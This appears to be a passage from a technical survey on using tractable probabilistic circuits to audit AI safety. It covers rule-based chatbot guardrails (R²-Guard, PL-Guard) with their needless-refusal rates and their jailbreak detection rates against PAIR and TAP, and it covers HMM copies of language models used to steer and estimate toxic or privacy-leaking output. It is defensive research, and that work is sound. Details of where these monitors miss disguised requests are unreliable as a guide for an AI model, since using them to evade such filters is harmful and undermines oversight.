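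Ascari and colleagues tested the method on two maps of a simulated city where pedestrians sometimes block the shortest route. On the smaller map, the agent repeats its previous move with probability 0.3 instead of taking the one it chose. There the new method had 98% fewer violations than the one-step shield when it learned its safety estimates in advance, and 75% fewer when it learned them during training. The 75% figure is the fairer comparison, because in the first case the method had information about the map before training. On the larger map, agents with the one-step shield also broke few rules, but they never learned to reach the goal.

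These tests assume correct rules and noise-free sensors, so each one-step probability is 0 or 1 and the probabilistic part of the logic has no effect. The rules also don't quite fit the smaller map. They treat stopping as always safe, but an agent that has just moved towards a pedestrian in the next cell and then chooses to stop has a 0.3 chance of moving again and hitting them. The program therefore gives stopping a 1.0 probability of being safe, when the true probability is 0.7. The learned estimate can make up for this because it is based on what happened after each choice.

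## Rule-based safety filters for chatbots

A shield for a learning agent scores an action before the agent takes it, and chatbot operators score text in a similar way. They run a second model, called a guardrail model, that reads the user's request or the chatbot's answer and outputs a single probability that it is unsafe. If that number is wrong, an auditor can't tell which part of the judgement failed. In two published filters, a neural model instead estimates the probability of basic facts about the text, such as whether it concerns self-harm, and inference over written rules turns these estimates into the probability that the text is unsafe.

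### R²-Guard's rules among harm categories

*R2-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2024) starts with the scores that existing moderation models give a text for categories such as "sexual" and "self-harm", plus a score for "unsafe". A direct rule links a category to the verdict ("self-harm" implies "unsafe"). An indirect rule links two categories ("self-harm/intent" implies "self-harm"). The conference version (Kang and Li, 2025) lists 35 direct and 17 indirect rules, each with a weight.

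As in ProbLog, a world makes every variable true or false, and here its score is

F(world) = [product of p over the true variables] × [product of (1 − p) over the false ones] × exp(sum of the weights of the rules that hold)

P(unsafe) = total F of the worlds where "unsafe" is true / total F of all worlds

This is a marginal query. The sum has 2ⁿ terms for n variables, or about 69 billion for the 36 variables of the 2025 rule set (35 categories and "unsafe").

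Kang and Li's example text scores 0.32 for self-harm, 0.42 for self-harm/intent, 0.45 for sexual content and 0.48 for unsafe, so no score reaches 0.5. Suppose there are only four rules: each of the three categories implies "unsafe", and intent implies self-harm. Suppose also that breaking a rule cuts a world's score to a third, which corresponds to a weight of 1.1. The two self-harm variables then contribute:

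| Self-harm | Intent | Product of scores | If "unsafe" is true | If "unsafe" is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.394 | 0.394 | 0.394 |
| Yes | No | 0.186 | 0.186 | 0.062 |
| No | Yes | 0.286 | 0.095 | 0.032 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.015 |
| Total | | 1 | 0.810 | 0.503 |

The ratio of the two totals is 1.61. For sexual content, the totals are 1 and 0.55 + 0.45/3 = 0.70, a ratio of 1.43. The odds of "unsafe" start at 0.48/0.52 = 0.92. Multiplying them by both ratios gives odds of 2.12, or a probability of 0.68. Adding up all 16 worlds gives the same result.

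### Is the clustered version exact?

The shortcut works because no rule connects sexual content to the self-harm variables once "unsafe" is fixed, so the sum splits into a product of one factor per group. This is a smooth and decomposable circuit, with a sum node over the two values of "unsafe" and, below each value, a product node over the groups.

Kang and Li's "circuit" version uses the same idea. It builds a graph of the categories with a link for each indirect rule, and a clustering algorithm divides the graph into a preset number of clusters. The program then takes the clusters in turn, summing over the worlds of each cluster's categories and "unsafe" to get a new probability of "unsafe".

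The result equals the full marginal if no rule crosses two clusters and each cluster starts from the probability that the previous one produced. If the clustering separated intent from self-harm in the example, the program would lose the rule between them and return 0.70 instead of 0.68. If every cluster started from the original 0.48, only the last cluster would count, and the result would be 0.57 if sexual content came last. The published pseudocode is ambiguous about the starting probability, but carrying it forward from one cluster to the next is the only sensible reading.

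For their example text, Kang and Li report 0.63 with the full sum and 0.65 with the clusters. An exact shortcut with the same rules and weights would match the full sum, so either the clustering cut some rules or the two versions had different weights. Kang and Li describe the clusters as a balance between precision and efficiency.

With the published rules, clustering can give the exact marginal. The 17 indirect rules leave the 35 categories in 19 groups with no rules between them, the largest with four members. Using these groups as the clusters reduces the number of terms from 69 billion to 168. Kang and Li measured 0.0062 seconds per text with clusters and 0.1123 without, using the 2024 version, which had fewer moderation models.

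### How well R²-Guard worked

Kang and Li measured how well each filter ranked unsafe texts above safe ones on six benchmarks, using the area under the precision-recall curve (1 is perfect). In the 2025 version, R²-Guard averaged 0.882. Taking the highest category score from the same moderation models gave 0.833, and LlamaGuard, a widely used guardrail model, got 0.772. With direct rules alone, R²-Guard averaged 0.841, so most of its gain over the highest category score came from the rules that relate categories to each other. On one benchmark, giving every rule the same weight of 5 or more worked about as well as learning the weights.

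All the direct rules point towards "unsafe", so every group's ratio is at least 1, and the rules can never bring the probability below the initial score. So they can't clear a harmless text that the moderation models scored too high. A ranking measure doesn't reveal this problem, because it doesn't depend on where the operator puts the cutoff.

The tests against jailbreaks, which are attempts to disguise a harmful request, used a cutoff of 0.5. R²-Guard flagged all the undisguised harmful requests and at least 94% of those altered by two kinds of automated attack. The clustered version flagged 58% of the requests altered by PAIR and 37% of those altered by TAP, two attacks in which another language model rewrites the request. But this test set contains no harmless requests, so a filter that flagged everything would score 100%.

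### How PL-Guard reads facts from a language model

Chatterji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PL-Guard*, use ProbLog for the rules and one general-purpose language model for all the facts. Someone first translates the written policy into a list of facts and a ProbLog program, once per policy. In the tests, the researchers wrote these with help from GPT-5.5 and checked them by hand. For each request, the filter then works as follows:

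1. The chatbot drafts an answer.
2. For each fact, a language model reads the request, the draft and a description of the fact, and has to reply True or False. The filter takes the probabilities of these two replies, q_T and q_F, and sets the fact's probability to q_T / (q_T + q_F).
3. ProbLog computes the probability of each rule.
4. If any rule for unsafe answers exceeds 0.5, the recommendation is to refuse or rewrite. Otherwise, if any rule for unnecessary refusals exceeds 0.5, it is to answer helpfully. If neither happens, it is to keep the draft.
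5. The chatbot writes the final answer with the rule probabilities and the recommendation in its prompt.

If the model puts a probability of 0.30 on True and 0.10 on False, the fact gets 0.75. It also gets 0.75 if the model puts 0.003 on True and 0.001 on False, even though almost all the probability is then on other replies.

The main version of the filter has 16 facts and 13 rules. Each rule joins two facts, such as "the request asks for help with hacking" and "the answer gives steps". ProbLog treats the facts as independent, so a rule's probability is the product of its two facts' probabilities. For "How do I blow up a balloon?", the filter assigned 0.867 to "the answer refuses" and 0.621 to "the context is benign". The product is about 0.54, so the filter recommended answering.

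ProbLog can also compute the probability that at least one rule holds, which requires a weighted model count because rules share facts. Chatterji and colleagues don't use this probability to choose the action, because many weak rules would together make it high. For example, eight independent rules at 0.1 each give 0.57. Using the strongest rule avoids this, and choosing the action then requires only 13 multiplications and a comparison.

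### Results on XSTest

XSTest is a benchmark of 250 safe prompts, many of which sound dangerous, and 200 unsafe ones. Chatterji and colleagues used Phi-3, Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter model, as the chatbot, the source of the facts, and the judge in a rival method. In that method, the judge reads the policy and the chatbot's draft and writes a verdict, and the chatbot then revises its answer.

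| Method | Harmful help on unsafe prompts | Needless refusals on safe prompts | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 alone | 22.0% | 2.0% | 12 |
| Policy in the prompt | 0.0% | 33.2% | 15 |
| Language-model judge | 6.0% | 5.2% | 33 |
| PL-Guard | 0.5% | 14.4% | 30 |

PL-Guard gave harmful help on 1 prompt (the judge did on 12) but needlessly refused 36 (the judge refused 13). Which filter is better depends on what the chatbot is for.

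Another language model, Qwen3.5, did the scoring, and Chatterji and colleagues treat its labels as estimates. A cruder check that searches for stock refusal phrases gave rates of 38.5% for harmful help and 15.2% for needless refusals with the judge, compared with 0.0% and 34.0% with PL-Guard. PL-Guard is stricter under both scoring methods, but the size of the errors differs between them.

They also varied the number of facts:

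| Facts | Harmful help | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 16.4% |
| 8 | 1.5% | 16.0% |
| 16 | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| 24 | 0.5% | 14.4% |

With 16 facts instead of 4, the chatbot gave harmful help on one prompt instead of four, a difference that could easily be chance. Comments in the published programs label them as XSTest policies, and the researchers chose the 16-fact version after seeing its results on the same prompts. A rule set written for one benchmark will probably do worse on other texts. The comparison with the judge doesn't isolate the effect of the rules, because the two methods also differ in how they read the model's opinion and how they instruct the chatbot to revise.

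### What an auditor can check

An auditor can log each fact's probability for a sample of conversations and compare each fact separately with human labels. The auditor can then delete a rule or move the cutoff and recompute every recommendation exactly from the logged probabilities, without calling the language model again. In R²-Guard, each group's ratio gives its exact effect on the odds, such as 1.61 for self-harm.

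Reading the program can also reveal mistakes. The 16-fact version of PL-Guard includes the fact "the answer redirects to a safe alternative", but no rule uses it, so it can't change any recommendation.

In one failure, a user asked for another person's official record. PL-Guard gave 0.060 to "the request is harmful" and 0.107 to "the answer is harmful", so the rule came to 0.006 and the filter kept the draft. The multiplication was correct, and the trace shows that the error, if it was one, lay in the facts. (The chatbot had pointed the user to the responsible government office, and Chatterji and colleagues think this was arguably safe, although XSTest labels the prompt unsafe.)

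Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, point out that explanations of this kind are faithful to the rules but don't show how the neural model arrived at its facts. The trace also ends at the recommendation, which the chatbot may ignore when it writes the final answer. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) objects more generally that guardrails can't guarantee anything if they need a language model to write or apply their rules.

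### Badly calibrated facts

Chatterji and colleagues acknowledge that their True/False scores are not calibrated. Most guardrail models have the same weakness because, as *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) describes, they also derive their probabilities from the scores of label words such as "safe" and "unsafe". *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that, across seven benchmarks, such probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by an average of 9.5 percentage points for Llama Guard 3 and 12.7 for Llama Guard 4.

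Errors of this size can easily change a decision. If the score for each of the two facts about the balloon could be off by 0.1 in either direction, their product could be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.70, a range that includes the cutoff. Chatterji and colleagues suggest using labelled examples to rescale the scores. This would have to be done separately for the most important facts.

### Facts that depend on each other

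Suppose an ambiguous request has an even chance of being harmful, and the answer is harmful exactly when the request is. Each fact then has probability 0.5, and so does the violation, but multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.25. In the balloon example, the two scores are compatible with any violation probability from 0.488 to 0.621, depending on how the facts are related, so even perfectly calibrated scores wouldn't be enough to decide.

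R²-Guard has the opposite problem. Its 35 categories come from four moderation systems, three of which have their own self-harm category, and no rule links these three categories. Suppose a text scores 0.3 in each of them and its initial score for "unsafe" is also 0.3. At the average learned weight of 5.57, one self-harm score raises the probability of "unsafe" to 0.38, and all three together raise it to 0.55. If the three systems learned from similar data and make the same mistakes, the filter counts one piece of evidence three times.

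Researchers disagree about how much the independence assumption matters. *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) found that it helps when a system learns its facts from final verdicts alone. Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, prove that it prevents a model from representing some kinds of uncertainty, such as when exactly one of two facts is true but it is unclear which. The second result is more relevant to a filter whose facts are already fixed. Van Krieken and colleagues, like Marra and colleagues, note that a programmer can represent dependence by adding more facts. For PL-Guard, the language model could score "the answer is harmful" assuming the request is harmful. In the ambiguous example, this would give 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, the correct result.

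### Missing rules

A filter can't detect a violation that no rule describes. To catch the request about another person's record, Chatterji and colleagues propose adding facts about third-party records and the user's authorisation. Mazza and Levi (2026) argue in *SCOPE* that simple rule sets also can't express real policies, which contain counts, exceptions and checks that depend on earlier answers. This criticism overstates the limits of ProbLog, which is a full programming language, but it is fair for rules that only join two facts.

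Mazza and Levi's system compiles a policy into ordinary Python code that sends narrow questions to small language models and combines their answers. The code can apply a rule such as "escalate after the third complaint", and an auditor can trace each verdict to the answers that produced it. But the small models return only labels, so the code outputs a verdict without a probability that the text broke the policy.

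## Estimating a language model's future output with a tractable copy

The filters in the previous section score a draft that the chatbot has already written. An auditor may also want to know, before the model writes anything, how likely its answer to a certain prompt is to be toxic, to repeat someone's phone number or to break a required format. The probability that a continuation has some property s is a sum:

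P(s | prompt) = sum over continuations of P(continuation | prompt) × P(s | prompt and continuation)

The last factor is 1 or 0 for a property like "contains a phone number", and can be anything from 0 to 1 for a property that a classifier scores, such as toxicity. Each term is easy to compute, but there are far too many continuations to sum over, as in the earlier example of the token in position 21.

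*Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (Ahmed, Belem and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why the sum doesn't break into smaller ones. The language model computes each token's probability from all the tokens before it, so even the probability that a text ends in the word "love" is intractable. If the classifier is a neural network, its score also doesn't split into a separate part for each token. Sampling avoids both problems but works badly for rare properties. Since 2023, researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, have therefore trained tractable models to imitate language models and computed the sum exactly for these copies.

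### A hidden Markov model as the copy

*Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation* (Zhang, Dang and colleagues, 2023) uses a hidden Markov model, which has a fixed number of hidden states. At each position in a text, the model moves to a next state with probabilities that depend only on the current state, then picks a token with probabilities that depend only on that next state.

A hidden Markov model can be written as a smooth and decomposable circuit. For each position and hidden state, a product node multiplies the probability of the token at that position by a node for all the later tokens. That node is a sum over the possible next states, weighted by the probability of moving to each. The circuit is decomposable because the two factors of each product share no variables, and smooth because all the children of each sum cover the same later tokens. One pass from the end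 of the text to its beginning therefore gives any marginal.

The researchers train the copy, a step known as distillation, by drawing many texts from the language model and choosing the copy's parameters to maximize the average log-probability of those texts. A later project drew 10 million texts from GPT-2 Large in 18 hours on one graphics processor and trained a copy with 4,096 states in another two hours.

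Here is an invented copy with two hidden states and a vocabulary of three tokens:

| | From or in state 1 | From or in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Next state is 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Next state is 2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Token is "okay" | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Token is "you" | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Token is "fool" | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Suppose that three tokens remain to be written, and that the copy gives each state a probability of 0.5 for the first of them.

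### The probability of satisfying a formal rule

*Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) presents Ctrl-G, a system that handles rules written as deterministic finite automata. Such an automaton moves between a fixed set of states as it reads tokens, and accepts the text if it ends in an accepting state. An automaton that detects the phrase "you fool" needs three states, A, B and C. It is in C, the accepting state, once the phrase has appeared. Before that, it is in B if the last token was "you" and in A otherwise.

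Let F(z, a) be the probability that the remaining tokens will bring the automaton from state a to an accepting state, given that the copy is in hidden state z. Ctrl-G computes it backwards from the end of the text:

F(z, a) = sum over next states z′ of P(z′ | z) × [sum over tokens x of P(x | z′) × F(z′, a after reading x)]

where the F on the right has one token fewer to go. At the end of the text, F is 1 in an accepting state and 0 elsewhere. This multiplies two circuits that split their variables in the same way, since the copy and the automaton both take the tokens from left to right. The time grows with the length of the text, the number of moves in the automaton and the square of the number of hidden states.

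With one token left and the automaton in B, only "fool" completes the phrase. Its probability is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.13 from hidden state 1, and 0.31 from hidden state 2. With two tokens left, the recursion gives completion probabilities for hidden states 1 and 2 of 0.166 and 0.405 from B, and 0.036 and 0.095 from A. If the first of the three tokens is "you", which is twice as common in state 2 as in state 1, the copy is in state 1 with probability 1/3 and in state 2 with probability 2/3. The phrase then appears with probability 0.166/3 + 0.405 × 2/3 = 0.325. If the first token is "okay" instead, the probability is 0.049.

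Ctrl-G then reweights each candidate token by the copy's probability that the rule will hold if that token comes next, just as the probabilistic shield reweights each action by its probability of being safe. Any token that would make the rule impossible to satisfy gets a probability of zero, so the finished text always satisfies the rule. In a story-editing test with the 7-billion-parameter model TULU2, Ctrl-G satisfied every rule about phrases and length, while GPT-4's success rate averaged 57% on story continuation.

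A copy with badly wrong probabilities would also score 100%, as long as it gave zero to the impossible tokens and only to those, so this score doesn't show that the copy is accurate. The quality of the text is better evidence. Zhang and colleagues compare Ctrl-G with a tool that only removes impossible tokens. Asked for a sentence ending in "in the park", that tool produced a jumble ending in "heavily secured.in the park", while Ctrl-G produced "A man and a woman are walking in the park". This suggests that the copy's probabilities are useful for choosing words, but neither result measures how close they are to the language model's.

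### Averaging a classifier over every continuation

No automaton recognizes toxicity, so *TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) uses a classifier instead. The paper computes the classifier's average output under the copy, which it calls the expected attribute probability. This is an expected prediction in which the missing features are the tokens not yet written.

To make the average tractable, TRACE restricts the classifier to a product of token weights:

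P(s | text) = w(x₁) × w(x₂) × … × w(xₙ)

Each token in the vocabulary has one weight between 0 and 1, and s is the absence of something unwanted, such as toxicity. The weights of the tokens already written are constants, so they move outside the sum. This leaves B(z), the average product of the future tokens' weights given the copy's current hidden state z.

To compute B(z), separate the next token from the later ones. Once the next hidden state z′ is fixed, the next token is independent of everything after it, so the average of the product is the product of the averages:

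B(z) = sum over z′ of P(z′ | z) × [sum over tokens x of P(x | z′) × w(x)] × B(z′)

where B(z′) has one token fewer to go, and B is 1 when no tokens are left. In circuit terms, TRACE sets the input nodes of the unknown tokens to the average weight in each hidden state instead of to 1.

In the invented copy, let "okay" and "you" have weight 1 and "fool" weight 0.2. The average weight is 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92 in state 1 and 0.68 in state 2. The recursion then gives:

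| Tokens left | B(1) | B(2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.9 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.68 = 0.896 | 0.3 × 0.92 + 0.7 × 0.68 = 0.752 |
| 2 | 0.828 × 0.896 + 0.068 × 0.752 = 0.793 | 0.276 × 0.896 + 0.476 × 0.752 = 0.605 |

The last row covers all nine two-token continuations. It doesn't depend on the prompt, so TRACE computes the table once for each classifier and reuses it. For each candidate token, it then only has to update the probabilities of the hidden states, average B over them and multiply by the weights of the tokens so far. Suppose the language model gives the three tokens probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2:

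| First token | Language model | Copy is in state 1 | Expected attribute probability | Steered probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| okay | 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.751 | 0.506 |
| you | 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.668 | 0.450 |
| fool | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.129 | 0.043 |

The steered probability is the product of the second and fourth columns, rescaled to sum to 1. "You" is less likely than "okay" after steering, although both have weight 1, because "you" makes state 2 more probable and "fool" is more common in that state. Before rescaling, the products sum to 0.593, the estimated probability that the finished text is not toxic, which an auditor would also want to know.

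### What TRACE achieved

Weng and colleagues tested TRACE on GPT-2 Large and Gemma-2B, which were small models even in 2025. They took 10,000 prompts for GPT-2 and 1,000 for Gemma from a collection that tends to elicit toxic text, and generated 25 continuations of each. The Perspective API, a commercial service, scored the toxicity. DPO, the competing method in the table, retrains the language model on pairs of preferred and rejected texts. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to another language model, and diversity is the share of distinct word pairs.

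| Model | Method | Highest toxicity of 25, average | Prompts with at least one toxic text | Perplexity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | None | 0.385 | 25.4% | 25.57 | 0.87 |
| | DPO | 0.180 | 2.6% | 21.59 | 0.76 |
| | TRACE | 0.187 | 2.6% | 27.51 | 0.87 |
| Gemma-2B | None | 0.359 | 23% | 15.75 | 0.86 |
| | DPO | 0.222 | 6% | 14.39 | 0.74 |
| | TRACE, copy trained on 1 million texts | 0.195 | 3% | 16.78 | 0.86 |
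| | TRACE, copy trained on 10 million texts | 0.189 | 2% | 17.68 | 0.86 |

TRACE matched DPO on GPT-2 and beat it on Gemma, without losing diversity. Generation took about 1.1 times as long as usual, and training a classifier for a new attribute took at most ten seconds. The paper also lists older methods, but their scores come from earlier publications, and two of the methods appear more toxic than unmodified GPT-2. The scoring service has probably changed since those scores were published, so the comparison with DPO, which the researchers ran themselves, is more reliable.

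The last two rows are thin evidence for Weng and colleagues' conclusion that the quality of the copy matters a lot. The toxicity scores differ by 0.006 over 1,000 prompts, and the texts from the better copy had a higher perplexity. A tenfold increase in training data barely changed the result.

### What a product of token weights leaves out

Weng and colleagues also measured how well a product of token weights can reproduce the Perspective scores. Its cross-entropy, an error measure that is lower for a better fit, was 0.386 for toxicity, compared with 0.007 for a neural classifier. Toxicity therefore does not factorize over tokens. A product of token weights gives "You fool" and "I was a fool" almost the same score, and no later token can make up for an earlier token's low weight, because every weight is at most 1. The score also tends to fall with length. If every token had a weight of 0.999,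 a text of 1,000 harmless tokens would score 0.37.

Weng and colleagues also distorted the scores before fitting the weights to them, to sharpen the contrast between acceptable and unacceptable texts. A text with a 50% chance of being non-toxic counted as 95%, and one with a 20% chance counted as 0.002%. This matters more for an audit than for steering, because the expected attribute probability becomes an exact average of scores that are no longer probabilities of toxicity. An auditor would have to refit the weights to the original scores.

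Ahmed and colleagues keep the neural classifier but replace the language model with a simpler one. They sample one continuation and build a model around it in which tokens are independent and texts similar to the sample are more probable than dissimilar ones. They then compute the classifier's average input exactly under that model, and approximate the classifier with a linear function near the sample. More than 95% of the steered texts had the desired property. But an estimate built around one likely continuation will tend to miss a rare harmful one that looks very different.

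### Using the language model for the prompt

A hidden Markov model carries little information from the prompt into the continuation. Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2026) show this in *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* with a sentence about someone who "fired" either a coach or an employee "after just one". A standard hidden Markov copy of GPT-2 Large predicted almost the same next words in both cases, although "season" and "game" fit a coach much better.

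Their hybrid encodes the prompt with the language model and predicts the text that follows with the hidden Markov model. The language model already turns the prompt into a list of numbers to predict the next token. A small trained layer converts this list into probabilities for the hidden Markov model's states, and that model continues from there. The part that models future text is the same for every prompt, so the backward tables of Ctrl-G and TRACE still work and need computing only once. The answers are still exact for the hybrid.

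The hybrid fitted the language model's continuations better, with perplexity about 10% to 15% lower across numbers of hidden states. The improvement was 60% for the next token and smaller for later tokens. With TRACE's method on GPT-2 Large, the average highest toxicity was 0.152, compared with 0.163 for the standard copy in a stricter setting of TRACE than the one in the table. The share of prompts with at least one toxic text was 1.5%, compared with 1.6%. The paper describes the change from 0.254 to 0.015 as a fall in average toxicity, but its full results show that these figures are shares of prompts. Generation took 1.14 times as long as without steering.

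The paper also proves a limit on how much information either kind of copy can pass from the prompt to the continuation. All of it has to go through one hidden state, so the limit in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states. A copy with 4,096 states can pass on at most 12 bits, and each additional bit requires twice as many states.

This limit matters for privacy audits. Suppose each prompt contains a different random ten-digit phone number, and the language model always begins its answer by repeating it. The true probability that the answer begins with the right number is then 1. But there are 10 billion such numbers, and each of the copy's 4,096 hidden states can give a high probability to only one of them. The copy's average probability for the right number is therefore at most 4,096 in 10 billion, or about 4 in 10 million, however much data it is trained on.

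### Nested formats and compact rules

A finite automaton can't represent unlimited nesting, such as the brackets in program code. *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models* (Scribner, Vergari and Belle, 2026) extends the calculation to automata with a stack, a memory that records which brackets are still open. To close everything in time, the text must first clear the top item on the stack and then the rest. The method sums over the possible lengths of the first part, in tokens, and the copy's possible hidden states at the end of it. Ctrl-G would need a separate automaton state for every possible stack, so the computation it needs grows exponentially with length, while the new method's running time grew only quadratically for simple brackets.

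*Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (Sun and Meel, 2026) deals with rules that have a short description but a huge deterministic automaton, such as "the tenth token from the end is one of these keywords". A deterministic automaton needs about 2^10 states to track which of the last ten tokens were keywords. A nondeterministic one, which may have several possible moves for the same token, needs only about ten. Exact counting is #P-complete for nondeterministic automata, so the method estimates the copy's probability from weighted samples, with a guaranteed bound on the error. On 500 rules with Gemma-4-E2B, it satisfied all of them in 28.5 seconds on average, while Ctrl-G finished 217 within the 256-second limit.

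Both papers check their calculations against brute force. Scribner and colleagues got identical probabilities for random two-state copies and texts of up to ten tokens. Sun and Meel could compute the exact value for 232 of their rules, and their estimates were all within 0.32% of it. These checks show that the methods compute the copy's probabilities correctly. Sun and Meel's copies had only 128 hidden states, and they state that their guarantee doesn't cover the difference between the copy and the language model.

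### Comparing the copy with the language model

For an audit, that difference is the main source of error, and none of these papers measures it for the probability of an event. The closest is the hybrid's test on held-out texts, which measures the fit to typical wording. A copy can do well on that test and still be wrong about rare events. If a property occurs in one text in 10,000 and the copy estimates one in 100,000, the error can lower the average log-likelihood by as little as 0.00014 per text.

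Steering can work without accurate probabilities because of the rescaling. If the copy halved all three expected attribute probabilities in the worked example, the steered probabilities would stay the same, but the auditor's estimate would fall from 0.593 to 0.297. The rescaling may also explain why better copies hardly changed the toxicity results.

For common events, the check is simple and would use the kind of samples that the toxicity tests already need. For each prompt, the auditor compares three figures:

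- the copy's expected attribute probability
- the average output of the same token-weight classifier on continuations sampled from the language model
- the share of those continuations that a trusted judge finds acceptable

The first two differ by the copy's error, and the last two differ by the classifier's. Comparing only the first with the last could miss these errors if they cancel out. The auditor should sample with the same settings that users get, because a common setting that drops the least likely tokens makes some rare texts impossible.

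GPT-2 Large produced at least one toxic text in 25 tries on 25.4% of prompts, which implies that at least 1.2% of its texts on these prompts were toxic. A few thousand samples are enough to check a rate like that. Estimating a one-in-a-million probability with a 10% error would require 100 million samples, which would take seven and a half days at the speed at which Weng and colleagues sampled GPT-2 Large. A larger model would take much longer. The copy's 10 million training texts would contain about ten examples of such an event.

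### Checking rare events with steered texts

A method from reinforcement learning suggests a cheaper check. *Learning Structured Reasoning via Tractable Trajectory Control* (2026) uses Ctrl-G to make a model's attempts at maths problems contain phrases such as "working backwards" or "try another way", so that it can learn from approaches it would rarely try on its own. This raised the average score of Qwen3-8B-Base on six maths benchmarks from 54.89 to 56.27. To correct for the steering, the method gives each text a weight:

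weight = probability of the text under the language model / probability of the text under steering

Every steered text satisfies the rule. If steering can also produce every text that satisfies it, the average weight is an unbiased estimate of the language model's probability of satisfying the rule. An auditor could compare this estimate with the copy's probability.

If the copy were perfect, every text would get the same weight. At each step, steering would multiply a token's probability by the chance of satisfying the rule after that token, divided by the chance before it. Over the whole text, the intermediate chances would cancel, leaving a weight equal to the true probability of satisfying the rule. If the rule holds for 2% of the language model's texts, every weight would be 0.02. Weights that vary widely for the same prompt and rule therefore reveal errors in the copy. They also make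 the average unreliable, because a few texts with large weights can dominate it, and a small sample will usually miss those texts and give too low an estimate.

In the maths experiments, a large share of the weights were below 10^-7, while others were above 0.1. This spread doesn't measure the copy's error alone, because the weights come from different problems and phrases, and the language model kept learning while the copy stayed fixed. But the texts with the lowest weights suggest that the copy's error accounts for some of it. In one, the model solved a geometry problem, drifted into nonsense and then produced "Going back to the soldiers whose chests", which satisfied the rule because it contains "going back". The language model would almost never have written this by itself.

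The same approach would work for toxicity. An auditor could steer towards toxic texts, have a trusted judge label the results, and average their weights, counting the non-toxic ones as zero. The judge can be a person or any classifier, because it only sees finished texts. Steering would miss toxic texts that contain no token with a low weight, so the auditor should mix in ordinary samples and adjust the weights for the mixture. The copy then only has to be good enough to find the rare texts.

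For some events, we can compute a guaranteed lower bound on the probability from the language model itself. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) estimates how likely a model is to continue the start of a given text with something very close to the original. Instead of sampling randomly, it searches for probable continuations within a set distance of the original and adds up their probabilities. In one example, the bound was about 0.01, or 89.4% of the average estimate from 10,000 samples. Computing it took about as much computation as drawing 20 random samples, which produced no match. If a copy gives such an event a probability below the bound, the copy is certainly wrong. The bound is less useful for a property like toxicity, because its probability is spread over too many texts for a search to find most of it.

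## Which safety questions can be put as exact queries

The probability that an auditor gets from a copy of a language model is exact, but it describes the copy. The other six uses of circuits have a similar gap, each in a different place:

| Use | What the model covers | Query | Structure it needs | Exact about | Still approximate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance costs with blank answers | Customers, and the cost predictor as a second circuit | Expected prediction and variance | A shared vtree and a deterministic predictor | The learned predictor's average over the learned population | Both circuits, learned from 936 records |
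| Discrimination patterns | Group, features and decision | Two conditionals per description, plus a search | Smooth and decomposable; the search bounds also need determinism and matching splits | Each score, and the absence of patterns if the search finishes | The match between the circuit and real decisions |
| Group parity | People, recorded decisions and a hidden fair label | Approval rate given the group | Smooth and decomposable, with a root that splits on label and group | The gap in the modelled population | The population, and what the hidden label means |
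| Decisions under changed inputs | Applicants and a decision rule | Chance that the decision stays the same, or a bound on the worst case | Determinism, and splits in a set order | The effect of new answers, and guaranteed bounds for given ranges | The ranges, how tight the bounds are, and general drift |
| Drone flights and agents' actions | Uncertain facts and written rules | Weighted model count | A circuit compiled from the rules | The chance that the rules hold, given the facts' probabilities | Maps, sensors and later steps |
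| Chatbot filters | Scores for facts about a text, and rules | Probability of "unsafe", or of each rule | Groups of facts with no rules between them, or independent facts | How the rules combine the scores | The scores, and dependence that no rule records |
| A language model's future output | A hidden Markov copy | Marginal over all continuations | A test that reads tokens in the same order as the copy | The copy's probability | The distance between the copy and the language model |

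In the exact cases, the arithmetic adds no error beyond rounding, so the last column lists what an auditor has to check by other means. All seven studies used public data, benchmarks and simulations. The insurance audit was a thought experiment, and none describes an audit that a regulator ordered or a company ran on a product in use.

### Four conditions

Morettin and colleagues give a template that covers many of these questions. The auditor supplies a condition on the input, a requirement on the output, a distribution over inputs and a threshold k, and asks whether

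P(requirement holds | condition holds) ≥ k

Suppose the requirement is approval, the condition is a steady income and k is 0.75. The loan circuit gives a probability of 0.76, so the bank passes. If nobody supplies a distribution, Morettin and colleagues use a uniform one, which here gives both groups equal weight. That lowers the probability to 0.737, and the bank fails.

Setting k to 1 gives ordinary formal verification, which allows no exceptions. This is too strict for many properties. For example, almost every classifier has some inputs so close to its cutoff that a tiny change flips the decision, so it would fail a test that allows no flips. An auditor can instead test whether tiny changes flip at most 1% of decisions, which a classifier can satisfy.

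The seven uses suggest that a safety question can become an exact query if it meets four conditions:

- Its event is a function of variables in the model.
- Someone can write the test for the event as a rule or circuit that divides the variables in the same way as the model.
- The operation that combines the test with the model is tractable.
- The model's distribution is close enough to the real one for the size of probability in question.

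The chatbot filter fails the first condition for requests about third-party records, because it has no fact about those records. Toxicity fails the second because nobody has a compact rule for it, and TRACE gives an exact answer about token weights instead. Averaging a logistic regression over a naive Bayes population fails the third, although both models are simple.

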